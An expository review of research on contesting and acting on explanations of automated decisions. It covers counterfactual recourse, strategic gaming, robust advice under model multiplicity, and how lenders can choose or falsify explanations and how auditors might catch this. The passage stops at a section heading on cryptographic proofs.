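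Huang and Grote worry about the burden of providing so many explanations. The computing should be easy, since a program can quickly test 1,023 versions of an application and report only those that change the decision. Getting an employer to run the test and send the results is probably harder. The test may also find nothing if the model has no input for race but infers it from home addresses.

A second kind of fault occurs when a pattern that holds for most people doesn't hold for the person being assessed. Huang and Grote describe Yaojun, a vegan whose hospital's model predicts that he is at high risk of chronic fatigue. According to the counterfactual, he would not be at high risk if he ate meat or other animal products. The model has presumably learned that vegans often get too little iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, and people with it tend to have too much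 iron. He can see from the counterfactual which pattern the model used and object that it doesn't apply to him.

He can do so only if he knows about vegan diets, iron and his own disorder, which is a lot to ask. Thalassaemia can also cause anaemia and fatigue itself, which Huang and Grote do not discuss, so Yaojun may be at high risk after all. The fault he has found in the model's reasoning about him is a good ground for review, but the prediction could still be right.

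The third kind covers errors in the data or the calculation. A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debt-to-income ratio is too high, but the ratio is wrong due to a clerical mistake, an outdated record or an incorrect formula. A counterfactual reveals the error only if it happens to mention the ratio.

The loan formula shows how easily a letter could fail to reveal such an error. Suppose a younger applicant earns €35,000 and owes €10,000, but the lender has recorded his debt as €30,000. The lender refuses him because his recorded score is 7 − 3 = 4, though his real score is 6. The smallest change that would reverse the refusal is €5,000 more income. The letter tells him this, and he sees nothing wrong because his recorded income is correct. If the letter had said that he needed a debt of €20,000 or less, he would have noticed the mistake at once.

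Huang and Grote would have the bank show people their records and ask whether the records are correct. This is cheaper and much more reliable than hoping that a counterfactual happens to reveal an error. To catch a wrong formula as well, the bank would have to show Aisha the ratio it calculated and the debts and income it used.

### Whether this decision was wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues set a higher standard by asking what evidence would justify reversing a decision under the lender's own principles. They prove that counterfactuals and two other popular methods, LIME and Anchors, can't provide it. Even when people combine these explanations with correct common sense, they learn only that the model makes a mistake somewhere near their case.

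It is common sense that people with almost identical finances should get the same decision. Suppose a lender refuses a man near retirement who owes €20,000 and earns €54,900, and the counterfactual explanation is that it would approve him if he earned €55,000. If the two cases deserve the same treatment, one of the decisions is wrong, but it could be the approval rather than the refusal.

LIME can conflict with common sense in a different way, for example by indicating that asking for a larger loan improves an applicant's chances. If larger loans are harder to repay, the model's estimates must be wrong for some similar applicants, but perhaps by too little to change any decision. Anchors looks for conditions under which similar cases nearly always get the same decision. These conditions may conflict with a sound belief about what should be enough to justify a loan, but that shows only that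 the decision in some similar case is wrong. Since most models make some mistakes, this is weak evidence that any one person's decision was wrong.

The result seems right, but it is narrower than it may sound. A nearby mistake could still be enough to start a review, which is all that Huang and Grote require. Freiesleben and colleagues also don't challenge the lender's principles and ask only whether it misjudged the person. The retirement counterfactual doesn't show that the applicant would have repaid, but she doesn't need to show that if the lender isn't allowed to use age.

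Three kinds of evidence could justify reversing a refusal. One comes from *model multiplicity*, the existence of many equally accurate models that treat some individuals differently. Suppose a lender repeats its training process 100 times with different random choices, and 60 of the resulting models refuse an applicant while 40 approve her. The 60 are wrong if her inputs warrant approval, and the 40 are wrong if they warrant refusal, so a model picked at random from the 100 has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her.

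Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to report this figure to applicants. It is a strong reason to review a borderline case, but not obviously a reason to reverse the refusal, since most of the models still refused her. A low figure proves little about whether the refusal was correct, because even if all 100 models refuse her, they may have learned the same mistake from the same records.

A person could also contest a refusal by showing that an input was wrong and that correcting it would change the decision. To check this, people would be able to run the model on a limited set of inputs that they choose. A lender that rejected the corrected result would have to doubt its own model.

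A person can also contest a decision with a fact that the model never considered. A student accused of cheating might produce early drafts and handwritten notes, and a professor would take them into account. A loan applicant could show the lender a contract to work for another eight years. Even a faithful explanation of the model would not contain this evidence, though it might suggest what to look for.

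### Letting people question the model

Huang and Grote also want people to be able to put a limited number of their own queries to the model. Behm could ask what would have happened with a better personality test result, and then with a different race, instead of only being told that a doctorate would have got him the job. This would also make it harder for the employer to send only the counterfactuals that suit it.

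The number of queries has to be limited because the answers can expose the model, or private information about other people. The loan formula would be exposed quickly. Suppose the applicant knows that her score is 2 and that the formula adds up weighted inputs. She asks for the score with €10,000 more income, with €10,000 more debt, and with R = 0. The answers are 4, 1 and 6, from which she can work out every weight. A lender could protect itself better by answering only "approved" or "refused", and a single query about R would still tell her that she would have got the loan if she were not near retirement.

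Knowing what to ask is harder. Huang and Grote compare the person asking to a patient with an unexplained headache who knows everything about her life except which part of it explains the headache. Behm knew he had bipolar disorder but might not have connected it with the test. People could start with their strongest suspicion or ask about several kinds of input, but neither approach is sure to work.

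Decision-makers could help by publishing which inputs matter most on average. This might mislead the loan applicant, since the age penalty looks small on average. Huang and Grote put more hope in case workers, who would know the model and earlier complaints and could suggest questions, as a doctor does. Case workers cost money, and the proposal has other drawbacks. People who understand a model can manipulate it, and those who are already well off may be best placed to do so. Companies would have to reveal more of their business secrets, and more about their decisions than institutions usually reveal when people make the decisions. Huang and Grote leave open how much of this is worth accepting.

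Testing every combination of three traits takes seven queries, but ten traits would take 1,023, which is more than any sensible limit on an applicant's queries would allow. The lender or a regulator could run some of these checks for everyone, so that applicants can use their few queries to ask about facts that only they know.

Huang and Grote argue for the proposal on philosophical grounds but do not test it. Researchers could test it by planting an error in some mock refusals, giving each participant five queries, and counting how many find the error with and without a case worker's help. They should also include refusals with no error, to see how often participants become convinced that there is one.

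## When applicants game the model and advice stops working

The better people understand a model, the more easily they can manipulate it. Researchers study this problem as *strategic classification*, in which people change their inputs to get a better decision from a model whose rules they know or can guess. People who honestly follow a recourse explanation can cause a similar problem, because the advice may lead many of them to change the same inputs. The applicants then no longer resemble the people whose records were used to train the model, so it may make more mistakes. Once the decision-maker retrains the model, the advice may stop working.

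### Earning a degree or faking activity

*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that uses a model to decide whom to interview for a software engineering job. In the company's records, good candidates often have a master's degree in the subject or a lot of activity on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. A rejected applicant could therefore earn the degree or make regular commits (saved changes to code). The degree would teach her software engineering, but she could also install a tool that makes a commit every day, which would improve her profile without improving her skills.

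Using the tool is *gaming*, because it improves the prediction but not her ability, whereas earning the degree is *improvement*, because her ability changes and she deserves the better prediction. The distinction doesn't depend on her intentions, since someone who commits more often because the company told her to may think she is doing exactly what it wants. For this reason, Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven avoid the word "gaming" in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (2023).

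Changing an input can improve the quality that the model predicts only if the input is a cause of that quality rather than an effect. A degree helps to make someone qualified, whereas GitHub activity is mostly a result of being qualified. Similarly, cough drops may make a patient look less likely to have Covid, but they don't treat the infection.

The table compares three ways of choosing advice. Here x is the applicant's current profile, c is the cost of changing it, and do(a) means carrying out action a. L̂ is the model's decision, where 1 means an interview, and L is 1 if she is really qualified. A small p marks values after she has acted, and t is a success probability that the company chooses, such as 90%.

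| Method | What it minimises | Condition | Advice if commits are cheaper than a degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | c(x, x′) over profiles x′ | L̂(x′) = 1 | Have a busier GitHub profile |
| Causal recourse | c(x, a) over actions a | P(L̂(Xᵖ) = 1, given x and do(a)) ≥ t | Make more commits |
| Improvement-focused causal recourse | c(x, a) over actions a | P(Lᵖ = 1, given x and do(a)) ≥ t | Earn the degree |

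The last two conditions differ only in whether they concern the model's decision or the applicant's real qualification. Causal recourse takes into account that a degree may also lead to more GitHub activity, but it still recommends making more commits if that is the easiest way to get an interview. Improvement-focused recourse can't recommend this, because more commits don't make the applicant a better engineer.

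*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) found in simulations that almost nobody improved by following counterfactual or causal advice when gaming was possible and paid off. When every input was a cause of being qualified, causal recourse also led to improvement. Improvement-focused advice took more effort to follow, but it was more likely to keep working after the model was retrained. It also requires more knowledge, because the company has to know what makes people qualified as well as how the inputs affect each other.

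### How advice can undo itself

König and colleagues study what happens when many people follow the same kind of advice. The process has four steps.

1. The company trains a model on past applicants. The model estimates the chance that someone with profile x is qualified, and the company invites her if that chance reaches a fixed threshold.
2. Rejected applicants follow the advice, which changes their profiles and perhaps their qualifications.
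3. The company refits the model on a mixture of old and new records: α × (records from before the advice) + (1 − α) × (records of rejected applicants after they acted).
4. The applicants apply again, and the refitted model L̂ᵐ judges them.

The advice is *performatively valid* for a group of people if the new model accepts every profile in the group that the old one accepted, however many people have acted on the advice. Formally, this means L̂ᵐ(x) ≥ L̂(x) for every profile x in the group and every α from 0 to 1.

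Suppose 100 applicants have busy GitHub profiles and 80 of them are qualified, while another 100 have quiet profiles and only 10 are qualified. The company's threshold is 50%, so it invites everyone with a busy profile and tells the others to commit more often. All 100 applicants with quiet profiles install the tool. The company now has records of 200 people with busy profiles, of whom 90, or 45%, are qualified. The refitted model therefore rejects them all, including the 80 qualified people whose profiles were busy from the start.

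If only 50 people had installed the tool, and five of them were qualified, the share would have been 85 out of 150, or 57%, and the advice would still have worked. The definition covers every possible mixture because a company can't know in advance how many people will follow its advice.

König and colleagues prove that advice stays valid if knowing which advice someone followed would add nothing to what her new profile shows about her qualifications. Assuming that the inputs and the outcome have no unmeasured common causes, only two things can break this condition:

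- The advice changes an effect, such as GitHub activity.
- The advice depends on an effect, for example because the model uses GitHub activity to decide whom to reject.

Because of the second problem, advice to earn a degree can also fail. In an example by König and colleagues, with 1,000 applicants, half have a degree. All 500 have active GitHub profiles, and the company invites them all because 275 (55%) are qualified. Among the 500 without a degree, the 225 with active profiles are all qualified, and none of the other 275 are. The company rejects those 275 and tells them to earn a degree, which makes 50 of them qualified. It now has records of 775 people with a degree and an active profile. Only 325 of them (42%) are qualified, so the refitted model rejects everyone with a degree.

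The degree is worth having in this example, but the rejected applicants had less of a hidden trait, which König and colleagues call autonomy. This could be inferred from their inactive profiles before they earned the degree, but not from their new profiles. A careful version of improvement-focused recourse would estimate that a degree gives each of these people only an 18% chance of becoming qualified, so with a target of 50% it wouldn't recommend one. A cruder version that relied on average effects might still recommend one, because 55% of all applicants would be qualified if they had a degree.

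König and colleagues prove that advice to change only causes stays valid if the hidden influences change before the second decision, as when a test uses new questions each day. They prove the same for certain kinds of causal equations, including linear ones with an added error term. Advice to change effects may still fail in both cases.

They tested the three methods on five kinds of simulated data and on college records, where the model predicted students' first-year grades. In one simulation, counterfactual and causal advice reduced by 70% to 100% the chance that a person with a given profile was qualified. On the college data, retraining cut the acceptance rate by nearly 80% for people who had followed such advice. The acceptance rate for people who had followed improvement-focused advice didn't change in any setting.

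König and colleagues set the difficulty of each change so that the effect was always easier to change than the cause, and each setting had only one cause and one effect. Their experiments therefore show what happens when gaming is the easier option, but not how often that is the case. For the college data, they also had to assume which inputs cause good grades.

Even applicants who really improve may be rejected again when the decision-maker has a fixed number of places. In 2021, König and colleagues pointed out that the threshold may rise as applicants improve. If the company has ten interviews to offer and 50 rejected people earn a degree, at least 40 of them will not get an interview, however good the advice was.

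### What advice does to accuracy

Advice can make a model less accurate even before anyone retrains it. Fokkema and colleagues compare a model's error rate with and without recourse. Suppose a lender's model is as accurate as possible and approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. The lender refuses people with a 10% chance, and it is wrong about one in ten of them. The advice that takes the least effort to follow moves these people exactly to the threshold, where the lender approves them. The lender's error rate for them then depends on whether they have really changed.

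- In the *compliant* case, they become as likely to repay as other people with their new profile. Half of them default, so the lender is wrong about half.
- In the *defiant* case, their chance of repaying stays at 10%, and the lender is wrong about nine in ten.

More generally, let A be the share of all applicants who are refused and follow the advice, and q the share of them who would have repaid anyway. The error rate rises by A × (½ − q) in the compliant case and by A × (1 − 2q) in the defiant case. Both amounts are positive because an accurate model refuses only people who would probably default, so q is below ½. In an example with two equal-sized groups, the error rate rises from roughly 10% to 31% if everyone improves and to 50% if nobody does.

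Fokkema and colleagues call recourse harmful whenever the error rate rises, but this measure leaves out some benefits. In the example where everyone improves, the share of applicants who borrow and repay rises from under half to more than two thirds, although defaults rise too. A lender that sets its threshold where it expects to break even would lose nothing, on average, on applicants who had really improved enough to reach it, so the main danger to the lender is the defiant case.

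The result also depends on the advice moving applicants only as far as the threshold. If the lender recommended only actions that gave people a 90% chance of repaying, it would be wrong about one in ten of them, the same rate as before. Fokkema and colleagues acknowledge that the repayment probability is what matters and note that methods designed to produce realistic profiles usually ignore it.

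The experiments mostly agree with the theory. On census data, with advice from Wachter and colleagues' method, the error rate of a simple linear model rose from 21% to 30%. But the error rate of one model based on decision trees fell from 15% to 5%, and the results on a dataset of credit records were too uncertain to draw a conclusion. Nobody had recorded what real people did after receiving advice, so the researchers used a separate model to generate the outcomes and assumed that everyone followed the advice.

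A lender that expects people to follow its advice can protect itself by raising the threshold. Suppose applicants can gain up to 3 points under the loan formula from earlier sections. If the lender requires 8 points instead of 5, only people who already score at least 5 can reach 8. An applicant who scores 6 has to gain 2 points to get a loan she would once have got without any effort. The applicant near retirement, who scores 2, still can't get one.

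If people only game the model, this strategy brings the error rate back to where it was, and the advice has just created extra work. If they improve, the lender can end up with fewer defaults, but the same people get loans as before. Fokkema's plain-language summary, *Consequences of Recourse In Binary Classification* (Fokkema, 2023), adds that counterfactuals can still give useful insight into a model when nobody needs to act on them.

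### Gaming outside the laboratory

The best field evidence comes from Kenya, where many lenders use phone records to decide who gets a small loan. For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) built a phone app that imitated these lenders' software. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), describes the design in detail. The researchers recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi, and the app recorded how they used their phones but not what they said or wrote. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to what the app predicted about them. For example, they offered up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings to anyone the app classified as a high earner.

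The researchers first measured how easily people could change each habit by paying them, for example, for every text they sent. They assumed that each further change is harder than the last, which leads to a simple rule:

change in behaviour = weight in the model ÷ cost of changing the behaviour

The standard model subtracted 0.395 cents from the payment for each outgoing text and added 0.625 cents for each outgoing call. The estimated costs were 0.035 for texts and 0.591 for calls. The rule therefore predicts that an average person will send 11 fewer texts but make only one more call. Relying heavily on texts makes a model easy to game, even though texts had a smaller weight than calls in this one.

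The researchers then trained a second model designed to account for these responses. It cut the penalty for each outgoing text to 0.107 cents and ignored incoming texts. Some participants saw the exact rule and a calculator for trying out different behaviour, while others knew only what the app was meant to predict. The table shows how people responded to the challenge about income.

| Behaviour | Standard model's payment per action (cents) | Change with the rule hidden | Change with the rule shown |
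|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing calls | +0.625 | −6.6 | +11.8 |
| Outgoing texts | −0.395 | +14.4 | −15.7 |
| Incoming texts | +0.065 | +12.0 | −11.9 |

People who couldn't see the rule still seem to have tried to look rich, but they made fewer calls and sent more texts, which lowered their payments. Those who saw the rule moved in the right direction on calls and outgoing texts. None of these changes is clearly different from zero by itself, but the combined results for several challenges are firmer. When people were shown the rule, the standard model's predictions got 23% worse, while the predictions of the model that anticipated gaming got only 9.3% worse.

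Every change in behaviour in this experiment was gaming, because sending fewer texts for a week doesn't raise anyone's income. Real borrowers might respond to a lender's rule partly by improving their finances. Even without gaming, the app predicted income poorly, since phone use explained only about 2% of the differences in income between people. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people will game a rule once they know it, but the 23% may not apply to other models.

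Björkegren and colleagues also cite evidence from government programmes. In Indonesia, after a census asked people whether they owned a flat-screen television, 16% fewer admitted in a later survey to owning one. People other than the decision subjects can also game a model. In Colombia, local officials learned the formula that decided who was poor enough for benefits, and the resulting manipulation was worth about 7% of the national health and social security budget.

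Other cases are harder to classify. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people listed qualifying for a larger loan among their top five reasons for saving in digital accounts. They are probably becoming safer borrowers if they keep saving, but they are gaming the lender if they withdraw the money as soon as the loan arrives.

### Advice that survives a new model

A lender may also replace its model for reasons unrelated to the advice it gave applicants, such as new data or routine maintenance. Because of model multiplicity, even retraining on the same data can produce a model that rejects an applicant who spent a year reaching a profile the old model would have accepted.

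*Robust recourse* is advice that should work under many possible replacements. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, consider all models whose training error is within a small tolerance ε of the best. They approximate this set with an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere around the best model's weights. The worst score that any model inside the ellipsoid gives to a profile x′ is

θ̂ᵀx′ − √(2ε × x′ᵀH⁻¹x′)

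The first term is the best model's score, where θ̂ is that model's weights. The square root is a safety margin. H describes how quickly the training error grows as the weights change, so the margin is large for profiles that good models score differently. The ElliCE method looks for the closest profile whose worst score reaches the threshold.

The loan formula shows why robust advice requires more of applicants. Suppose that equally good models give income a weight anywhere from 1.8 to 2.2 instead of exactly 2. The applicant near retirement needs weight × income to be at least 11, because debt and age take off 6 points and she needs 5. With a weight of 2, an income of €55,000 is enough. With a weight of 1.8, she needs about €61,100. To follow robust advice, she would therefore have to earn about €21,100 more instead of €15,000 more. Turbal and colleagues prove that, apart from some trivial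 exceptions, a larger tolerance means a longer distance.

In tests on credit records from FICO, ElliCE's advice kept working for more people than that of an earlier method, T:Rex, but the changes it recommended were larger. When a neural network was retrained several times, ElliCE's advice worked under every new network for everyone, while T:Rex's did for 83% of people. ElliCE's recommended changes were 13% larger. In a harder test that randomly disturbed the network's weights, ElliCE's advice still worked for everyone and T:Rex's worked for 1% of people, with ElliCE's changes 60% larger.

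ElliCE's guarantee applies only to models inside the ellipsoid. For neural networks, the method also assumes that only the last layer changes. If a lender switched from a neural network to decision trees, the guarantee would no longer apply.

*Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) works with a list of candidate models, which can be of different types. One test on German credit records used 24 linear models and limited how much each person could change. On average, 92.5% of people could get approval from a single model. Only 64.4% could satisfy every model when they could take a different action for each, and only 57.2% could satisfy all 24 with one action. When the limit was two and a half times as large, Jabbari's method succeeded for 99.7%. Robust advice therefore mainly excludes people who can't make large changes.

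A guarantee for a list of models also gives little assurance about models that aren't on it. With a small budget on data about reoffending, Jabbari's method satisfied all 24 listed models for 59.5% of people, but it satisfied another 50 similar models for only 30.5%. ElliCE satisfied those 50 for 36% of people.

### Making the decision-maker share the work

*Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026) objects that robust recourse puts the whole burden of keeping advice valid on the person who follows it, and argues that this burden falls unevenly. It proves that, for sufficiently flexible models, advice becomes more robust only as it moves people towards profiles where favourable past outcomes increasingly outnumber unfavourable ones. Such profiles usually reflect what the majority does. In hiring, for example, robust advice might favour a formal degree and a steady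 career over teaching oneself.

In tests on 36 datasets, methods whose advice stayed valid more often also tended to produce larger differences between groups in the burden of rejection and recourse. Some settings kept increasing these differences after validity had reached its maximum, so people faced a greater burden without getting more reliable advice. Jabbari's results are less clear. On one credit dataset, giving people a larger budget reduced the gap in success between younger and older people from 36.7 to 19.6 percentage points, but on the reoffending data it increased the gap between women and men from 7.0 to 16.5 points. Many of these estimates are very uncertain.

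Ganesh and colleagues propose that the decision-maker train several equally accurate models whenever it updates its system, and use the one that honours the most past advice. If a randomly chosen new model would accept a person with probability p, the chance that at least one of k models accepts her is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With ten models, this is 99.9% for p = 0.5 but only 40% for p = 0.05. The proposal helps most with borderline profiles, which seems right, because a lender shouldn't search for a model that approves someone who will almost certainly default. It also adds little work, since developers already train many models before choosing one.

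The formula is too optimistic for a whole population, because the lender can use only one model at a time. Suppose 50 people each have a 50% chance of acceptance, and the models' decisions about them are unrelated. The best of ten models would keep the advice valid for about 30 of them. The real figure could be higher, because people with similar profiles will tend to succeed or fail together. In the experiments, choosing among ten models kept more advice valid, and choosing among 100 kept still more, but not always all of it. When no model keeps all the advice valid, the lender has to decide which applicants' advice will fail.

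A lender could also keep its promise without choosing a special model. Wachter and colleagues suggested guaranteeing a counterfactual for a fixed period, so that anyone who reached the stated profile in time would get the loan whatever the new model predicted. This would protect all 50 people. The lender would bear the cost if the advice was bad, so it would have a good reason to recommend improvement rather than gaming. Both arrangements bind only the lender that makes the promise, whereas robust advice may also help a person who applies elsewhere.

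### Whether secrecy is the answer

Many decision-makers respond to gaming by hiding their rules and retraining often. The Kenyan experiment offers some support for secrecy, since showing people the standard rule made its predictions considerably worse. But Björkegren and colleagues point out that people may discover a secret rule anyway, perhaps at a bad time for the lender. Secrecy would also put people at a disadvantage if they can't work out the rule or pay someone who has. In the experiment, the tenth of participants who found gaming easiest could do it at least 2.5 times as easily as the tenth who found it hardest.

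Retraining can be a slow remedy. In a simulation from the 2020 version of the Kenyan paper, gaming raised the standard model's squared error to 3,961. One round of retraining reduced the error to 626, two rounds to 8.4 and a thousand rounds to 1.96. A model that anticipated gaming had an error of 1.94 without any retraining, but 10.8 when the researchers misjudged how hard gaming was. A real lender might wait months in each round to see who repays, and would lose money while it waited.

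The more ambitious reply is that decision-makers have less to hide when their models rely on causes. König and colleagues recommended in 2021 that decision-makers measure causes where they can. If the software company judged applicants only by their training and experience, it could publish its rule, and people who responded to it would become better engineers. But its decisions would be less accurate, because a company that ignored GitHub would find it harder to recognise good self-taught programmers. Those programmers would also lose their best way of proving their ability.

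People can also fake the record of a cause, for example by moving a debt to a relative for a week. Björkegren and colleagues similarly object to sorting inputs into safe and unsafe ones, since people can manipulate most behaviour with some effort. The appeal to causes is therefore strongest for inputs the decision-maker can verify, such as a degree or a salary.

A company can reasonably withhold from applicants the exact weight of an input that predicts well but is easy to fake, such as the number of commits. If it does, it should also avoid recommending changes to that input. But the risk of gaming doesn't justify hiding the 4 points the lender deducts for being near retirement, because applicants can't game their age.

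## When the decision-maker chooses or distorts the explanation

A lender can hide its retirement penalty without lying, because many counterfactuals are true of the same refusal and the lender chooses which to put in the letter. The risk that applicants will game the model can justify leaving out some inputs, but a lender can also leave out inputs that would embarrass it.

### Choosing among true explanations

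The lender can choose to give the applicant near retirement a counterfactual about her income, her debt or her age, and only the one about age would give her grounds for a complaint. With real models, lenders have far more counterfactuals to choose from. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) report more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in a German credit dataset with 20 inputs.

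Sullivan and Kasirzadeh use the term *explanation hacking* for searching the possible counterfactuals for one that suits the searcher. They compare it to p-hacking in the social sciences, where researchers keep collecting data or switching variables until a result is statistically significant. A company could even give different stakeholders mutually exclusive explanations.

None of this has to be deliberate. Suppose the lender tries ten kinds of letter and keeps the one that leads to the fewest complaints. It will probably end up with a letter about income, even though nobody decided to hide the age penalty.

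As a safeguard, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh recommend *pre-registration*. Researchers would state in advance how their method picks counterfactuals and what values it assumes, and stick to it even when they dislike the result. This would stop a lender from choosing a convenient explanation for each applicant, but not from choosing a convenient method. A lender could pre-register the rule "report the smallest change in income and debt" and never mention age to any applicant. An auditor who read the rule would at least see that it leaves out age.

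They also want to stop people, including users, from browsing candidate explanations in real time. That part of the proposal seems too broad, because hacking is harmful when the party with something to hide runs the search and reports only one result. Huang and Grote would let applicants put their own queries to a model, and an applicant who searches for evidence of discrimination may find that the model really does depend on age.

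### Explanations that carry advertisements

A company might also pick an explanation because somebody pays for it. In *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities*, Greene, Martens and colleagues (2023) propose selling advertising space next to explanations. They hope the revenue would encourage companies to explain more decisions, but also examine how it could corrupt the explanations.

In their example, a company's software rejects a job applicant called Sally. She would have got an interview if she could program in Python or had an MBA from a top business school. Advertisers bid in an automatic auction to appear beside the explanation, and the company gets a share of what they pay. If business schools pay more per click than Python courses do, the company earns more by telling Sally to get an MBA, which would take far more time and money than learning Python.

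Greene and colleagues simulated several such strategies with a credit model and 330 applicants, then scaled the results up to 75.5 million credit card applications, their estimate of the number made in the United States in a year. They assumed that advertisers would pay ten times as much for four of the inputs, including housing and employment, as for the others.

| Strategy | Revenue ($ million) | Increase |
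|---|---|---|
| Use the explanation method's standard settings | 4.5 | – |
| Prefer explanations with valuable inputs | 9.4 | 110% |
| Add an unnecessary valuable input | 11.2 | 151% |
| Refuse more applicants | 14.7 | 229% |
| Refuse more applicants and add an unnecessary input | 45.1 | 907% |

The sums per person behind the last row are tiny. Under the paper's assumptions, an explanation with a valuable input earns the lender about 88 cents on average from a refused applicant and 4 cents from an approved one. Each extra refusal therefore brings in about 84 cents, which few lenders would accept in exchange for turning away good borrowers, a loss the simulation leaves out. The more realistic danger is that a lender picks a more lucrative explanation for someone it has already refused, since this costs it almost nothing. Greene and colleagues also mention fake job advertisements, where whoever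 posts them could reject every applicant without losing anything.

### When the two sides want different things

Bordt and colleagues distinguish *cooperative* contexts, such as engineers using an explanation to find faults in their own model, from *adversarial* ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to an applicant who may sue. The bank would rather make the decision impossible to contest. They criticize *post-hoc* explanations, which are produced after a decision because the model is too complicated to read. People can use such an explanation to contest a decision or do better next time only if it is true, and the bank has little incentive to make it true.

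The bank can also influence the explanation in many ways without breaking any rule of good practice. It chooses the explanation method, the method's settings, the model and the group of people the method compares the applicant with. Bordt and colleagues applied four attribution methods to the same prediction by the same model, and the methods identified different inputs as the most important. In another test, two models made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but their explanations could differ even when their predictions matched. On the German credit data, fewer than half of one model's counterfactuals for a typical person also worked for a second model.

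These results count against Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's suggestion that hacking is a problem only for counterfactuals. A lender that wanted to hide the age penalty could compare the applicant with a typical applicant near retirement instead of a younger one. Either comparison would produce an accurate attribution, but her age would appear only in the one based on a younger applicant.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model usually has no single true reason for a decision, so nobody can show that the bank picked the wrong one. The first claim seems right, but the second is too pessimistic, because the two attributions above answer different questions and a regulator could specify which one lenders have to answer. Specifying the comparison group would remove one of the bank's choices, though the bank would still choose its model. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Counterfactual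 Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) that companies can build unfair models whose explanations look fair under audit.

### Why one person cannot catch a lie

A lender could also send a false explanation. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare this to a nightclub bouncer who turns a man away because of his skin colour but blames his white shoes. The man knows that his shoes are white and that he was turned away, but he can't tell whether the bouncer turns away everyone in white shoes.

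Suppose the lender writes to the applicant near retirement: "We require 2 × income − debt to be at least 9, whatever the applicant's age." This is false, because younger applicants need only 5. But it is consistent with everything she knows, since her own figure is 8 − 2 = 6.

Le Merrer and Trédan prove that this problem is general. For any single decision, some rule that ignores the forbidden inputs would have produced the same result. For yes-or-no decisions, exactly half of all such rules would have. A dishonest company can therefore always describe one of these rules instead of the one it used, and a person who sees only her own inputs, decision and explanation cannot expose the lie. Le Merrer and Trédan also cite earlier research that found Facebook's explanations of its advertisements incomplete and sometimes misleading.

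The proof doesn't apply to someone with outside information. If the applicant knows that a younger colleague with the same income and debt got the loan, she has evidence that the letter is false. The methods in this table are meant to supply such evidence more systematically.

| Method | Access it needs | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing people's explanations | Several people's inputs, decisions and explanations | That a stated rule is false, if two cases contradict it |
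| Auditing | Permission to run the model, or its code and training data | How the model treats the cases the auditor tries |
| Commitment to a fixed model | A short published code, but not the model | That a model the lender later reveals or proves it used is the one it fixed earlier |
| Cryptographic proof | The commitment and a proof for each explanation | That the lender computed the explanation from that model by the stated method |

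### Comparing explanations across people

Le Merrer and Trédan suggest looking for two people who match on every permitted input but get different decisions. Such a pair proves that the model uses a forbidden input. With the loan formula, anyone whose income and debt give a figure of at least 5 but less than 9 could form a pair with someone in the other age group.

To see how hard it is to find pairs, they trained 30 small neural networks on German credit records. They then took 50 people and gave each of them the other 49 people's values for four sensitive inputs. Changing all four at once altered 4.25% of decisions, and changing only sex and marital status altered 0.27%. If a share p of tests reveals a contradiction, the chance that n tests all miss it is

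(1 − p)ⁿ

Le Merrer and Trédan calculate that a user would need 160 tests when changing all four inputs and 2,555 when changing only sex and marital status. They give the confidence level as 99%, but these figures correspond to 99.9%, and 99% would take roughly 110 and 1,700 tests. Either number is too many for one applicant but manageable for a consumer group, unless the lender blocks repeated queries. A large penalty that affects many people would take fewer tests to find.

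One contradiction is enough to prove a rule false, but showing that a lender's explanations are generally accurate takes much more data. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, consider a group of users who pool their decisions and explanations. Each explanation consists of a simple rule and a region, the set of similar people for whom the rule should hold. The group can check a rule only against other users in the rule's region.

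Let λ be the smallest share of the population that any of these regions covers. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of people the group needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. If every region covers at least one person in twenty, 1,000 records will include about 50 or more for checking each rule, but a million records will include only about one from a region that covers one person in a million.

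Regions can be far smaller than that. In one mathematical example with d inputs, any reasonably accurate explanation of a common type covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population. With 20 inputs, that is less than one person in a billion. The example is artificial, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that some explanations of models with few inputs can be checked this way. So their conclusion that groups of users can never guarantee a model is trustworthy is more convincing for models with hundreds of inputs than for a simple loan model.

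They also stress that an explanation can pass the check and still not be trustworthy. A group could check the lender's rule for applicants near retirement against thousands of those applicants, find no errors, and never learn that younger applicants face an easier rule.

### Giving an auditor access

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that checking explanations of complex models requires an auditor with more access than users have. Bordt and colleagues reply, in effect, that such an auditor does not need the explanations. Anyone who can run the model can test its decisions directly, for instance by changing R. The company also has no reason to pick explanations that reveal its own discrimination.

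That argument is strong when the auditor knows what to look for, but explanations could suggest where to start when the auditor doesn't. *XAudit* (2022) found in experiments that explanations considerably reduced the average number of queries an auditor needed, although in theory the benefit varied widely between explanation methods. It left incorrect explanations to later research, so its results are most relevant when the auditor can tell that the explanations are honest.

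An auditor with the source code and training data can do more, such as checking how the company implemented its explanation method or retraining the model with different settings. But Bordt and colleagues point out that the auditor may still have no basis for objecting to the company's choice among reasonable designs, and that examining a system built by a large team could take more staff than a regulator has. They say that a society unwilling to leave companies any such discretion has to forbid models too complicated to read.

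An audit is also of little use if the company then uses a different model. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) note in *ExpProof* that secrecy makes this easy. A company can decide with one model and explain another, switch models for particular people, or change the model after the audit.

### Proving which model and method the lender used

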